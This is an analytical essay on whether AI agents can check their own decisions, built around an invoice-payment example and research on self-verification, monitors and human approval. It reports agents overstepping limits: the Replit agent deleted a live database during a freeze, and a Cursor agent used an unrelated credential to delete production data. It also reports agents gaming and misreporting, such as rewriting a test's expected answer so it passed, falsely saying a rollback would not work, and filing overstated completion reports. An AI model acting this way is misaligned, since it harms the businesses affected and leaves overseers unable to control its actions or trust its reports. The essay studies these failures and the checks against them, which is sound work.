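Even a check that tests for the right thing will make mistakes. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 invoices in a month and gets 2% of them wrong. A check that detects 80% of wrong payments and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct ones would catch 16 of the 20 wrong payments and miss 4. It would also stop 49 of the 980 correct payments and pass the other 931.

The clerk who handles the alarms therefore receives 65 invoices, and only 16 of them, about a quarter, are wrong. With so many false alarms, the clerk is likely to stop taking them seriously, even though the check works as its designers promised.

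As for the payments that pass, 931 of 935 are correct, or about 99.6%. Bayes' rule, which shows how evidence should change a probability, gives the general result. If *e* is the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

P(correct given a pass) = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) ÷ [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *d*)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.931 ÷ 0.935, or about 99.6%. But 98% of the payments were correct before anyone checked them, so passing the check raises the figure by only about 1.6 percentage points. Even with a useless check that passed everything, 98% of the approved payments would be correct.

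A pass is also weaker evidence when the agent makes more mistakes. If the agent got 20% of its payments wrong, the same check would pass 760 correct payments and 40 wrong ones, so a payment that passed would have a 95% chance of being correct. That percentage applies only to what the check tests, and a three-way match can't reveal the manager's phone call.

### A second check

Suppose the firm adds a second check with the same detection and false alarm rates. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it catches 80% of the 4 remaining wrong payments and leaves about 1. It also stops about 47 more correct payments, which is a lot of extra work to find three errors.

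If the new check has the same blind spots as the old one, all 4 wrong payments pass again, and the second approval makes the firm no safer. Blind spots can come from the evidence as well as from the checker. If the warehouse miscounted the cartons, a clerk and a second model that both rely on that count will repeat the mistake.

AI models are likely to share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Buying the second model from another provider may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models used as judges, found errors about as correlated between providers as within one. Using a different type of model does not guarantee independent errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated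 nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judging model.

Some variety among checks still helps. *The Horizon Gap* reports an experiment in which three different monitors outperformed three copies of the same monitor by a factor of 2.4, with equal computing power. To find out whether a second check is worth having, a firm could plant known errors and count how many of the first check's misses the second one catches, which can't be worked out from each check's overall accuracy.

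### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth doing when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

error probability × detection rate × loss per error > cost of review, including false alarms

Suppose each wrong payment in the invented month would cost the firm $500. Catching 16 of them saves $8,000. If a clerk's review costs $4 per invoice and each of the 49 false alarms costs $40 to sort out, the total cost is $5,960, so the review saves the firm a net $2,040.

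If the clerk is tired and catches only 40% of the errors, the saving drops to $4,000 and the review loses money. With these costs, the clerk has to catch about 60% of the errors for the review to break even. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers who saw only a short description refused 45% of the forbidden requests, so a person with an approve button may not catch enough errors to justify the cost.

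More reviews can lower the detection rate. Bhatia and Neuman warn that users who are asked for approval too often learn to approve without reading. If errors are more common in new suppliers' bills, the firm might do better to have the clerk review only those. If 10% of those payments were wrong, an 80% detection rate would save $40 per invoice at a cost of about $6.

The calculation changes again if the firm can undo a mistake. If recovering a wrong payment costs $100 and always succeeds, reviewing all 1,000 invoices beforehand saves only $1,600, far less than the review costs. But the firm can recover only the wrong payments it notices. If it notices one in five, the average loss per wrong payment rises to $420 and the review saves $6,720, which makes it worthwhile again.

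Bhatia and Neuman argue that reversibility should be the main factor in deciding how cautious an agent must be. Under the cost condition, reversibility matters less. A $4 review may not be justified for an irreversible $2 payment, but it probably is for a large payment that the firm could recover only after months in court.

The answer also depends on whose losses the firm counts. If all 400 cartons arrived and the warehouse miscounted, a payment of $4,560 leaves the supplier $240 short and the firm $240 better off. A firm that counts only its own losses has no reason to pay for a check that would find this error, unless it expects to be held responsible for it.

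## The argument that agents must check their own decisions

Suppose the finance manager turns off approvals, so that the invoice agent pays suppliers without waiting for a clerk. Something still has to catch the wrong payments, and one answer is that the agent must do it. The argument has four premises:

1. A digital worker acts before anyone reviews its decision.
2. Some of its decisions will be wrong, and nobody can undo some of its actions.
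3. Only a check before the action prevents the harm in those cases.
4. If nobody else is in a position to make that check, the agent must make it.

The conclusion is that a digital worker must check its own decisions.

Much of this argument comes from companies that profit from agents. MindStudio, which sells an agent builder, recommends in *How to Make AI Agents Verify Their Own Work Before Handoff* that the agent test its output against a clear standard so that the customer doesn't have to check it every time. Zartis, a software consultancy, argues that an agent with a defined test for its work can be trusted with autonomous tasks and need only interrupt a person when something fails. Schmid (2026) similarly writes in his blog post *Can We Close the Loop in 2026?* that good agents try to catch their own mistakes before saying they have finished.

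Academic researchers also argue for caution before irreversible actions. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which comes from Brown University rather than a company that sells agents, argues that common tests reward agents for continuing when they lack information, evidence or authority, because an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that checked. The paper proposes that agents pause instead. However, it wants software outside the model to enforce the pause, which is different from trusting the agent to check itself.

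### Acting without review

A digital worker acts without review because the firm has set it up that way. In some jobs the firm has no alternative, because a person couldn't check the decision in time. A driverless taxi can't wait for its passenger to decide whether it should brake, and in Axios's *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, OpenAI's Sam Altman gives the example of intercepting incoming missiles. But when an invoice is due in thirty days, the digital worker has plenty of time to ask a clerk.

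In an office, the usual obstacle to human review is volume. Osmani, in *Own the Outer Loop*, points out that an agent can produce more software than a person can review. Review is often incomplete even when a person is there to do it. *Soei* (2026), a paper on keeping records of coding agents' work, examined episodes that each had a person at the end, and about one in four of those that changed code still finished unverified. *Soei* warns that this last human check disappears when agents merge and deploy code without approval of each step.

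The premise about errors is easy to support. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a simulated test in which even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time. The test's designers were looking for risky behaviour, so agents may well fail less often in ordinary office work. Irreversible actions are less common, making up 0.8% of the nearly one million tool calls in Anthropic's study. The argument therefore applies to a small share of what agents do, but that share includes every payment the invoice agent makes.

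### Limits and undo buttons

A firm can prevent harm by restricting the invoice agent to pending payments, so the claim that only a prior check can do so is too strong. Duet (2026), in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority*, argues that organisations have to set such boundaries from outside because agents lack the implicit constraints that people work under. A new clerk, for example, would probably hesitate before emptying the firm's account, even if nobody had told them not to.

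Making actions reversible also helps. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, coding agents can roll back changes that go wrong and work in a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes don't affect live systems. The survey describes this as harder on the web and on ordinary desktops, where some actions are partly irreversible.

A defender could reply that a permission limit is a check before the action. This saves the claim that actions need prior checks but undermines the next step, that the agent must do the checking, because the payment system does it instead. Limits and rollback also don't cover every case. An agent that must be able to send $4,560 can send it to the wrong supplier, and the bank may not get it back. The firm still needs a prior check on irreversible actions within the agent's authority.

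### Who else could check?

The last premise depends on nobody else being available. Usually a rule, a second model or a clerk could do the job.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built a check that combines fixed rules with a second model. Their software intercepts each tool call before it runs and applies three tests. It checks for missing required details, tries to confirm the system's current state, and uses the second model to judge whether the user has authorised this particular action. That model is given the conversation but not the agent's reasoning. If a test fails, the software blocks the call and reports what is missing. The agent can then request the missing item, try one limited verification, or hand the case to a person.

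The experiment tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from human resources and IT operations. In 120 hazardous scenarios, the agent should have stopped. In the other 24, the user had supplied whatever was needed. With only a written instruction to pause when necessary, the agents stopped in 63% to 83% of the hazardous scenarios, depending on the model. With the external check, they stopped in 88% to 91%.

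The instruction also made some agents much less useful. GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised tasks with no instruction, 1 with the instruction and 22 with the external check. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 7, 2 and 19 respectively. Both Gemini models, however, became more useful with the instruction. The experiment was a simulation with only 24 authorised tasks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but it does show that a firm can put a check between an agent and its tools.

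Even if no suitable check exists, it doesn't follow that the agent must check itself, because the firm could decide not to let it take the action. The argument depends on the assumption that the agent should have the job.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. Replit's service lets people build software by describing it in plain English. The customer affected was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr says the database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when the agent was supposed to change nothing.

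Lemkin had told the agent to make "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But these instructions were only text for the agent to read, and no software blocked a destructive command until Lemkin approved it. Replit also used one database for both development and the live app, so a command the agent ran while building could destroy real records.

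Much of the story comes from Lemkin's posts and the agent's replies to him. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model asked for an explanation will produce a plausible one. The Stack was sceptical, describing the app as a quickly built pet project and noting that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts. However, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

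Separate databases would have prevented the loss by putting the live records out of the agent's reach. Masad announced this change within days, and Replit's documentation now describes the agent's sessions as connected to a development database. Blocking destructive commands until Lemkin approved them would also have worked, provided he read the request before approving it. A self-check might have caught the conflict with the freeze, but the agent had already acted against repeated instructions, and the same model would have been interpreting them again.

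The agent told Lemkin that the deletion could not be rolled back, but he tried a rollback and recovered the data. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described the feature. SaaStr says the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery. A rollback feature gives customers little protection if they believe an agent that wrongly says it won't work.

Separating the agent from live data can also fail. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an April 2026 accident at PocketOS, a car rental platform. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a staging (test) environment when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in a file unrelated to its task. The deletion removed the company's production database and its backups.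 The separation failed because the agent could find a credential that worked outside the test environment.

### What "must check" could mean

The conclusion that an agent must check its own decisions can mean three things, and the argument supports them to very different degrees.

**The agent must perform a check.** This requires only that the agent review its work before acting. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026), a paper on customer service agents, includes a simple version for comparison. A model proposes an action, and a second prompt tells the same model to check whether the action follows the user's instructions and the firm's policies, and whether every identifier and calculation matches the conversation. The model returns its reasoning, a verdict and, if necessary, a correction.

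For the carton invoice, a self-check might catch that the agent had multiplied the price by 400 instead of 380. It takes little effort, and the firm can still add other checks. Even if self-checks miss many errors, it is reasonable to have agents do them as long as nobody relaxes the other checks as a result.

**The agent must be the last check.** In this version of the argument, an agent approves its own payment, and nothing independent checks it before it reaches the bank. This conclusion holds only if no independent rule, model or person could make the final check. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary computer screens, takes the opposite position, that an agent must never certify its own completed work. The usual worry, as rickhigh explains in *Loop / Harness Engineering*, is that the agent evaluates its output with the same model, context and reasoning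 process that produced it, so whatever misled it the first time can mislead it again.

Even people who want AI to check an agent's decisions often want a different AI to do it. *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Elena Kvochko, who runs Trustguard AI, as saying, "You don't want AI to grade its own work." She compares using a separate AI as the checker to a newsroom with a writer and an editor.

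**The agent must bear the responsibility.** *Agentic AI self-correction*, by Weights & Biases, which sells tools to AI developers, says that true agency "means taking responsibility" and that responsibility is meaningless without the ability to notice and fix mistakes. *Digital Workers* (2025), by Maisa, which sells digital workers, advises customers to "hold the systems accountable for results".

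Noticing mistakes may be necessary for responsibility, but it isn't enough. A thermostat detects that a room is too cold and corrects it, yet nobody holds it responsible for the heating bill. The four premises don't cover who should explain a wrong payment or compensate the supplier, so a firm can accept the case for self-checks without knowing who is responsible when they fail.

### Who checks the checker?

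If an agent's decision needs checking because it might be wrong, the check needs checking for the same reason. A second model could check the first, a third could check the second, and so on forever. Replacing one of the models with a clerk doesn't solve the problem, because clerks also make mistakes.

One reply is that the chain can end in a fact that doesn't depend on the checker's opinion of the agent's work, such as whether the bank's record shows that $4,560 left the account, or whether a software test passes. *Agentic AI Needs a Verify Phase, Not Just a Bigger Prompt* (2026) recommends that an agent read a record back after changing it, instead of trusting its "own narration". The agent is still checking itself, but the check is better because the database can show that the agent was wrong.

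*Task-State Governance* describes a more independent check, in which a separate verifier examines fresh screenshots for visible evidence that the agent made the intended change. The verifier also confirms that protected fields still show the same values, because an agent could correct a supplier's address and accidentally alter the bank details on the same page.

An external fact ends the chain only if it reaches the checker unaltered. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin complained during his project that the agent was producing fake data and "lying about our unit test". A real test result would have been an external fact, but the agent's report of one was just another claim. The evidence must also be recent. *Soei* asks whether the evidence that a change works is newer than the change, since a test that passed at noon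 doesn't show whether code the agent rewrote at one o'clock works.

Facts can also arrive too late. The bank's record shows that money went to the wrong supplier only after it has gone, so a check before payment must rely on facts such as the purchase order, the delivery count and the account details on file, which may also be wrong. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* points out that outside coding there is often no clean test of whether the agent did the right thing. For example, no database records what the finance manager promised on the phone.

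Somebody also has to choose which facts count. A rule that compares the payment with the delivery record works only if paying for what arrived is the right policy, and deciding that takes judgement. A check against external facts can therefore still be wrong, but it lets a firm stop adding checkers when another one would cost more than the errors it would be likely to catch.

### The argument that a person must decide

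The opposing argument is that whoever makes a final decision must be accountable for it, which means being able to explain it and bear the consequences. An agent can't do this, so a person must make the final decision.

GitLab, itself a software vendor, gives a version of this in its advice to customers, writing that an agent "can hold capability, but not accountability". It recommends that one named person answer for the result and that people continue to make decisions on matters such as hiring. Sarginson (2026) calls for verifiable human authorisation in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*.

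The weak point is the assumption that whoever answers for a decision must also make it. Employers answer for decisions their staff make. If a firm's old RPA robot pays a matching invoice, the firm answers for the payment even though no person looked at it. By the same reasoning, the finance manager could answer for the $4,560 without approving it.

But somebody could explain the robot's payment by pointing to its rules, whereas the agent had no rule for handling the missing cartons. If the supplier complains, the manager may be able to pay compensation but not explain the decision. Sandle (2026), in *Why human approval is not enough*, suggests asking whether a reviewer can understand why the agent reached its conclusion. If not, adding an approval step doesn't solve the problem, since the clerk who approved the payment can't explain it either.

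In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a different case for human control, based on risk. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing and news, and considered how greater autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. Greater autonomy can also bring benefits, such as more help with less effort, but they find no clear benefit from full autonomy. They base these conclusions on their analysis of the sources and did not measure accident rates at each level of autonomy.

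They object to less than the title may suggest. They define a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. An invoice agent that chooses among tools its developers gave it would sit one level below that on their five-level scale. They favour such semi-autonomous systems over fully autonomous ones, depending on the task and on what the people involved do. They also ask for reliable overrides and clear boundaries, neither of which requires a person to approve every payment.

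As a historical warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. This is a good argument for keeping people involved when a mistake could start a nuclear war. But those people had other evidence to consult and a strong reason to pay attention, and a clerk who checks hundreds of invoices a day may have neither.

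### Approving hundreds of actions

If a person must make every final decision, the invoice clerk must check all 400 payments each day. This would take over three and a half hours at the speed of reviewers using the best of Hossain and colleagues' approval screens.

Many firms would hurry the clerk instead. An executive at the networking vendor Extreme Networks argues in TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* that approval can become a "ritual without meaning". The analyst Fern Halper, quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, distinguishes people who actively reason about the work from people who review outputs and click. The accountability argument requires a person to make the decision, and someone who rubber-stamps an output hasn't really made it.

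The best reply is to have people make fewer decisions and make them properly. GitLab recommends sorting work by its stakes and how easily the firm can reverse it. Under this approach, people keep the consequential decisions, and agents take work that is limited, checkable and easy to correct. GitLab compares this with a spacecraft that must operate alone after separating from its rocket. Engineers decide long before launch which choices the craft can make and which must wait for people on the ground.

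For the invoices, the finance manager might let the agent pay up to $1,000 to existing suppliers when all three documents match, and require approval for everything else. She would never see most of the payments, but she would have made a decision about them that she could explain and change. Whoever handles the remaining approvals would also have to be free to refuse them. A clerk who is reprimanded for every late payment will soon learn to approve whatever comes in. Dan Leiva, an adviser quoted by TechTarget, says the responsible person needs the authority to stop the process without being penalised for it.

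This reply no longer requires a person to make every final decision, but it still requires a person to decide what the agent may do alone. It works only if something enforces that decision. The TechRadar article imagines an agent that fixes a network fault at 4 a.m. and makes three other changes, all broader than intended. Nothing in its constraints required it to flag them. In the morning, a person reads the logs, assumes the problem is solved and moves on.

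Firms also can't set limits in advance for every situation. The manager can reserve large payments for a clerk because the payment system can check the amount, but a promise made to a supplier by phone or an ambiguous delivery note may not trigger any rule. GitLab advises firms to work out where an agent's judgement is likely to fail and when it should hand control back. In cases nobody foresaw, the agent must still notice that something is wrong before it can hand control back.

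## How well agents check their own work

Researchers can measure how often an agent notices its own mistakes. They have mostly done so with coding agents, because running the finished program shows whether the agent judged it correctly.

### The self-check loop

An agent that checks its own work usually works in a loop. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example in which the model GLM-5.2 had to complete an unfinished proof that *n* + *m* always equals *m* + *n*. The model could use Coq, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows.

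1. The agent produced a candidate, meaning a first complete attempt, by filling both gaps in the proof.
2. It tested the candidate by running it through Coq.
3. It read the result. Coq had rejected line 13, and the agent concluded that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction.
4. It repaired that step.
5. It ran the new version through Coq, which accepted it.
6. It reported that the task was complete.

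The invoice agent could do the same with the carton bill. It might draft a payment of $4,800, compare the draft with the delivery record and find that only 380 cartons arrived. It might then change the amount to $4,560, compare again and tell the finance manager. Any of these steps can go wrong. The agent might never open the delivery record, misread it, or tell the manager about a comparison it didn't make.

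### From rereading to testing

Early self-checks often had no external checker such as Coq, a proof assistant. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, had a model criticise its own answer and try again. Researchers found that year that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. A model that only rereads its answer gets no new information. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do science, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) cite the developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, who reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

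Tools supply the missing information, as Coq did when it rejected line 13 and gave GLM-5.2 feedback that the model had not generated itself. Developers have also begun to train models to check and revise their answers over several turns, instead of only asking them to do so.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured how much running its code helps a model. They set 17 tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote correct code in 32.9% of attempts when it had to answer in one go, and in 65.9% when it could run the code and revise it. Other models gained less. GPT-5.6 Luna became more likely to succeed at least once in three attempts, but no more likely to succeed in all three. Succeeding every time matters more to a firm that wants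 every payment to be right.

### Ten agents at the command line

Luo and colleagues tested ten agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each agent attempted every task three times. Three language models then read the transcripts and marked where the agent first had a complete candidate solution and what its first round of checks showed. Luo and colleagues replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the official grader, whose result the agent never saw. This let them compare the agent's judgement of its solution with whether the solution was correct at that point.

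| Measure | Average | Range across the ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that the agent checked | 99.5% | 98.1% to 100% |
| Wrong candidates that the check caught (the detection rate) | 61.4% | 48.9% to 71.5% |
| Correct candidates that passed the check | 90.3% | 86.8% to 93.1% |
| Passed candidates that were correct | 51.5% | 29.8% to 67.3% |
| Detected errors that the agent went on to repair | 49.4% | 23.7% to 75.7% |

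The agents almost always checked their work, although their basic instructions didn't tell them to. When a check flagged an error, the candidate was wrong 93% of the time. A pass was much weaker evidence that a candidate was right, because nearly four in ten wrong candidates passed.

The loop was still well worth running, because it raised average accuracy from 32% for the first candidates to 57% for the final answers. Even the agent that gained least improved by almost 15 percentage points. By a rough calculation from each agent's figures, errors that the first round caught and the agent then fixed account for about 19 of the 25 points gained on average. The rest presumably came from errors that the first round missed and the agent fixed later, since the detection rate covers only the first round.

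These results support having an agent check its work, but they give little reason to make that check the final one. Without the official grader, a user who accepted every candidate that passed the first check would have accepted about as many wrong ones as right ones.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. On 20 transcripts that people had reviewed, the three labelling models got all the labels right in 77% to 87% of cases. All ten agents also ran on the same surrounding software, and Luo and colleagues accept that other software might change how and how often agents check.

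### What a pass means for a more accurate agent

Passes were so unreliable partly because the tasks were hard and only about a third of the first candidates were right. Bayes' rule, introduced earlier for the invoice checks, shows how much the share of correct candidates affects the reliability of a pass.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 candidates and 300 are correct. At the study's average rates, 271 of the correct candidates would pass the check, along with 270 of the 700 wrong ones, so a candidate that passed would have about a 50% chance of being correct.

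If the agent got 90% of 1,000 candidates right, 812 of the 900 correct ones would pass the check, but only 39 of the 100 wrong ones would. A candidate that passed would then have about a 95% chance of being correct. If the candidates were payments, though, the firm would still send 39 wrong ones that had passed the check.

The 90% case is an extrapolation, because no agent in the study got even half of its first candidates right. The four agents with the best first attempts also had the lowest detection rates, between 49% and 58%, perhaps because the mistakes a stronger agent still makes are harder to spot. If the detection rate fell to 49%, a payment that passed the check would still have about a 94% chance of being correct, but 51 wrong payments would get through instead of 39. A firm that buys a better model can therefore expect fewer errors, but the model may not catch a larger share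 of them.

### Training an agent on its own mistakes

Developers often improve a small model (the student) by training it to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). In the usual method, the teacher does the whole task, so the student learns from examples of checking and repairing the teacher's candidate answers. Once deployed, the student has to check its own answers, which may contain quite different errors.

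Luo and colleagues instead have the student work until it has a complete candidate, right or wrong. The teacher then takes over with the same history and files, tests the candidate, repairs any errors and tests again. The researchers keep only the runs that pass the official grader, and they train the student only on the teacher's part. They call this method Student-Conditioned Verification Distillation.

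The new method, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher, raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate on TerminalBench2.1 from 46% to 63%. The usual method raised it to 55% with the same tasks and number of examples. Two other Qwen models gained 10 and 12 points from the new method. Both methods lowered the smallest model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software projects, but the usual method lowered it from 62% to 36%, and the new method only to 60%.

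To test whether the student's own mistakes made the difference, Luo and colleagues trained the smallest model on several versions of the data. It solved 33% of the tasks when its training data contained its own candidates and 29% when the data contained the teacher's. That gap is not large for three runs of 89 tasks, but it is in the same direction as the other results.

Across the three models, a little over half of the improvement came from work after the first candidate, and the rest from better first attempts. Developers therefore seem able to train self-checking. But the best of these students still failed more than a third of the tasks, and none matched its teacher.

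### Tests that miss the mistake

Agents choose their own tests, so they miss any errors those tests don't cover. Hamdi and colleagues studied what goes wrong when agents choose badly. Across six models and two kinds of surrounding software, agents submitted 926 finished programs, and 249 failed the independent evaluation. Language models sorted these failures into six overlapping types, and another model settled disagreements.

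In 73% of the failures, the agent's tests left out conditions that mattered. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating structures only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70%, the agent relied on general properties that an incorrect program might also have. An invoice agent would make this mistake if it concluded that a bill was right because 400 cartons at $12 come to $4,800. That sum would be correct even if some of the cartons were missing.

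In 4% of failures, the test itself was faulty. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed a margin of error larger than the movement it was supposed to measure, so a program that always answered zero would have passed. In another 6%, the agent changed the program after its last test and submitted the new version without checking it.

In 28.5% of the failures, the test and the program contained the same error. In one case, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a material, then relied on that misinterpretation both to write the program and to work out what answers it should give. The program's answers matched the expected ones, but four of the five official checks failed. More tests by the same agent would not have helped unless at least one used a source other than the agent's own understanding of the task.

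In the most worrying type, which made up 12% of the failures, the agent changed a test or reinterpreted its result to fit the program. In one task, Kimi K3 had written a test with the correct expected answer. When its program gave a different answer, it replaced the expected answer with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output, so the test passed.

The agent may not have meant to cheat, since tests are sometimes wrong and an agent that sees a mismatch has to decide which side to correct. The 12% figure also covers only failed submissions, not all of the agents' work. Still, the invoice agent could likewise decide that the warehouse had miscounted and change 380 to 400 in the delivery record. A firm can prevent this particular error by giving the agent read-only access to delivery records.

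Being good at a task doesn't guarantee being good at testing it. When models had to write programs or tests in a single attempt, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the best programs, 87% of which were correct. But only half of its tests both accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones that Hamdi and colleagues had prepared, compared with 83% of GPT-6 Astra's tests.

Hamdi and colleagues also had one of these two models write the program and the other test it and decide when to submit. With GPT-6 Astra writing and Claude Fable 5.1 testing, 79 of 85 submissions were correct, the best result in the study. However, neither model had the chance to run and test its own code alone, so the improvement may come as much from running the code as from having a separate tester.

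### When a passing test is evidence of something else

An agent can run a reasonable test, get a genuine pass and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) traces how this happened in a repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites.

Programs often hold text back briefly before sending it to the screen, and a "flush" command sends it immediately. In this part of Django, the flush command did nothing. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, was supposed to fix it. The model instead changed the write command to send every piece of text immediately, and the flush command still did nothing.

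The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The test passed because each write now caused a flush, and the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. Gao exposed the error by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before giving the flush command. The change also made the program crash when it sent text to a destination that had no flush command, which had previously worked.

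Suppose the finance manager asks the invoice agent to confirm that the carton supplier has received its money. The agent searches the bank's records for a payment to that supplier, finds one and says yes, but the payment was for last month's delivery. The bank's record is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the supplier has received the payment the manager asked about. A better check would match the invoice number and the amount as well as the name.

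Gao also tested interpretation separately, by giving two models records of completed tests and asking what the records established. Of 128 responses, 122 contained a usable verdict, all of them correct. But 16 of the 122 misreported a fact and another 11 claimed more than the evidence allowed, errors that grading the verdicts alone would have missed. Only 95 responses got everything right.

Gao's repair experiments used two fairly small models and do not estimate how often such errors happen. In the Django case, though, running the same test again would have been useless because it would have passed for the same wrong reason.

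### Judging an action as one's own

Some decisions can't be checked with a test, so the agent can only judge its own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied whether models rate an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. They compared three setups across ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the first, a user showed the model an action in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the second, the model rated the action in the same reply that produced it. In the third, the action appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

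Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct code from incorrect code. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct piece of code gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

In a comparison involving GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the score for telling correct code from incorrect code was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a new conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the code was the model's previous reply and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in one reply. A score of 0.89 means that the model rates incorrect code above correct code in about 11 of every 100 pairs, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99. The score fell mainly because the model gave its incorrect code higher ratings. These scores are not averages for all ten models, and the bias did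 not appear in every combination of model and task.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point on a ten-point scale. The code's position in the conversation mattered more, and the effect was strongest when the model really had written it. A developer who tests a self-check on somebody else's code could easily miss the problem, because the score stayed at 0.99 in all three arrangements when the code came from another model.

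The experiment closest to office work, of these, used a simulated company's email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the disclosure was its own. Large shifts in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason when judging the security risks of code. The bias persisted, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it. They tested this on only one model and one task, so the result doesn't rule out that reasoning helps elsewhere.

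An easy remedy is to put the action in a new conversation before asking for a judgement. An invoice agent that has just drafted the $4,560 payment could pass the draft and the three documents to a fresh copy of the same model. The copy would be free of this bias but would still have the model's other blind spots, which is one reason to use a rule or a different model instead. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, so nobody yet knows how strong the bias is after hours of work on a long task.

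### Reports of finished work

An agent ends its work with a report, and a finance manager responsible for the agent's payments may have little else to go on. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real conversations between software developers and coding agents. In 162 of them (37%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported. Of those 162 reports, 100 contained two or more such claims.

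The researchers separately classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, though the agent had often done real work. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy system was still running the previous version. Another ran a program that looks for faults in code and kept only the line of output giving the number of files checked. It reported "All clean", although that line showed only that the program had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

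Users who challenged a claim typically needed three more messages to resolve it, and one case in ten took nine or more. These figures exclude any false claims that nobody noticed. An accounts clerk who receives the message "all invoices reconciled" may have no reason to question it until a supplier reports a problem.

The same researchers built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in the same reports, it caught 60%, and 79% of those it flagged were unfaithful. The result is promising for an independent check, although the researchers acknowledge their own labels could share some of the detector's errors. The detector also needs a complete record of what the agent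 did.

All these reports came from public software projects whose developers had agreed to log their sessions. The researchers do not offer 37% as an estimate for coding agents in general, and they have not tested the detector inside companies.

### From code to invoices

None of these studies measured how well an agent checks its own payments. The loop's failures have little to do with programming, so an office agent could also leave out a condition, repeat its own misreading, judge its own decision too leniently or overstate what it did. The studies don't show how often it would do so, and there are reasons to expect it to do either better or worse than the agents they tested.

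Routine invoices are probably easier than the tasks in these tests, which researchers choose partly for their difficulty. If the agent gets most payments right the first time, a pass from its own check is more likely to be correct than it was on TerminalBench2.1. Comparing an amount with a purchase order is also simpler than testing a program for vibrating structures.

An invoice agent can't test a payment the way a coding agent can test a program. Ding and colleagues observe that claims are easier to audit when an outside verifier, such as a proof checker, determines whether they are right. Accounts departments have a partial equivalent in the three-way match. No comparable check exists for a promise made by phone, so the agent would have to rely on unaided judgement, which worked badly for models in 2023.

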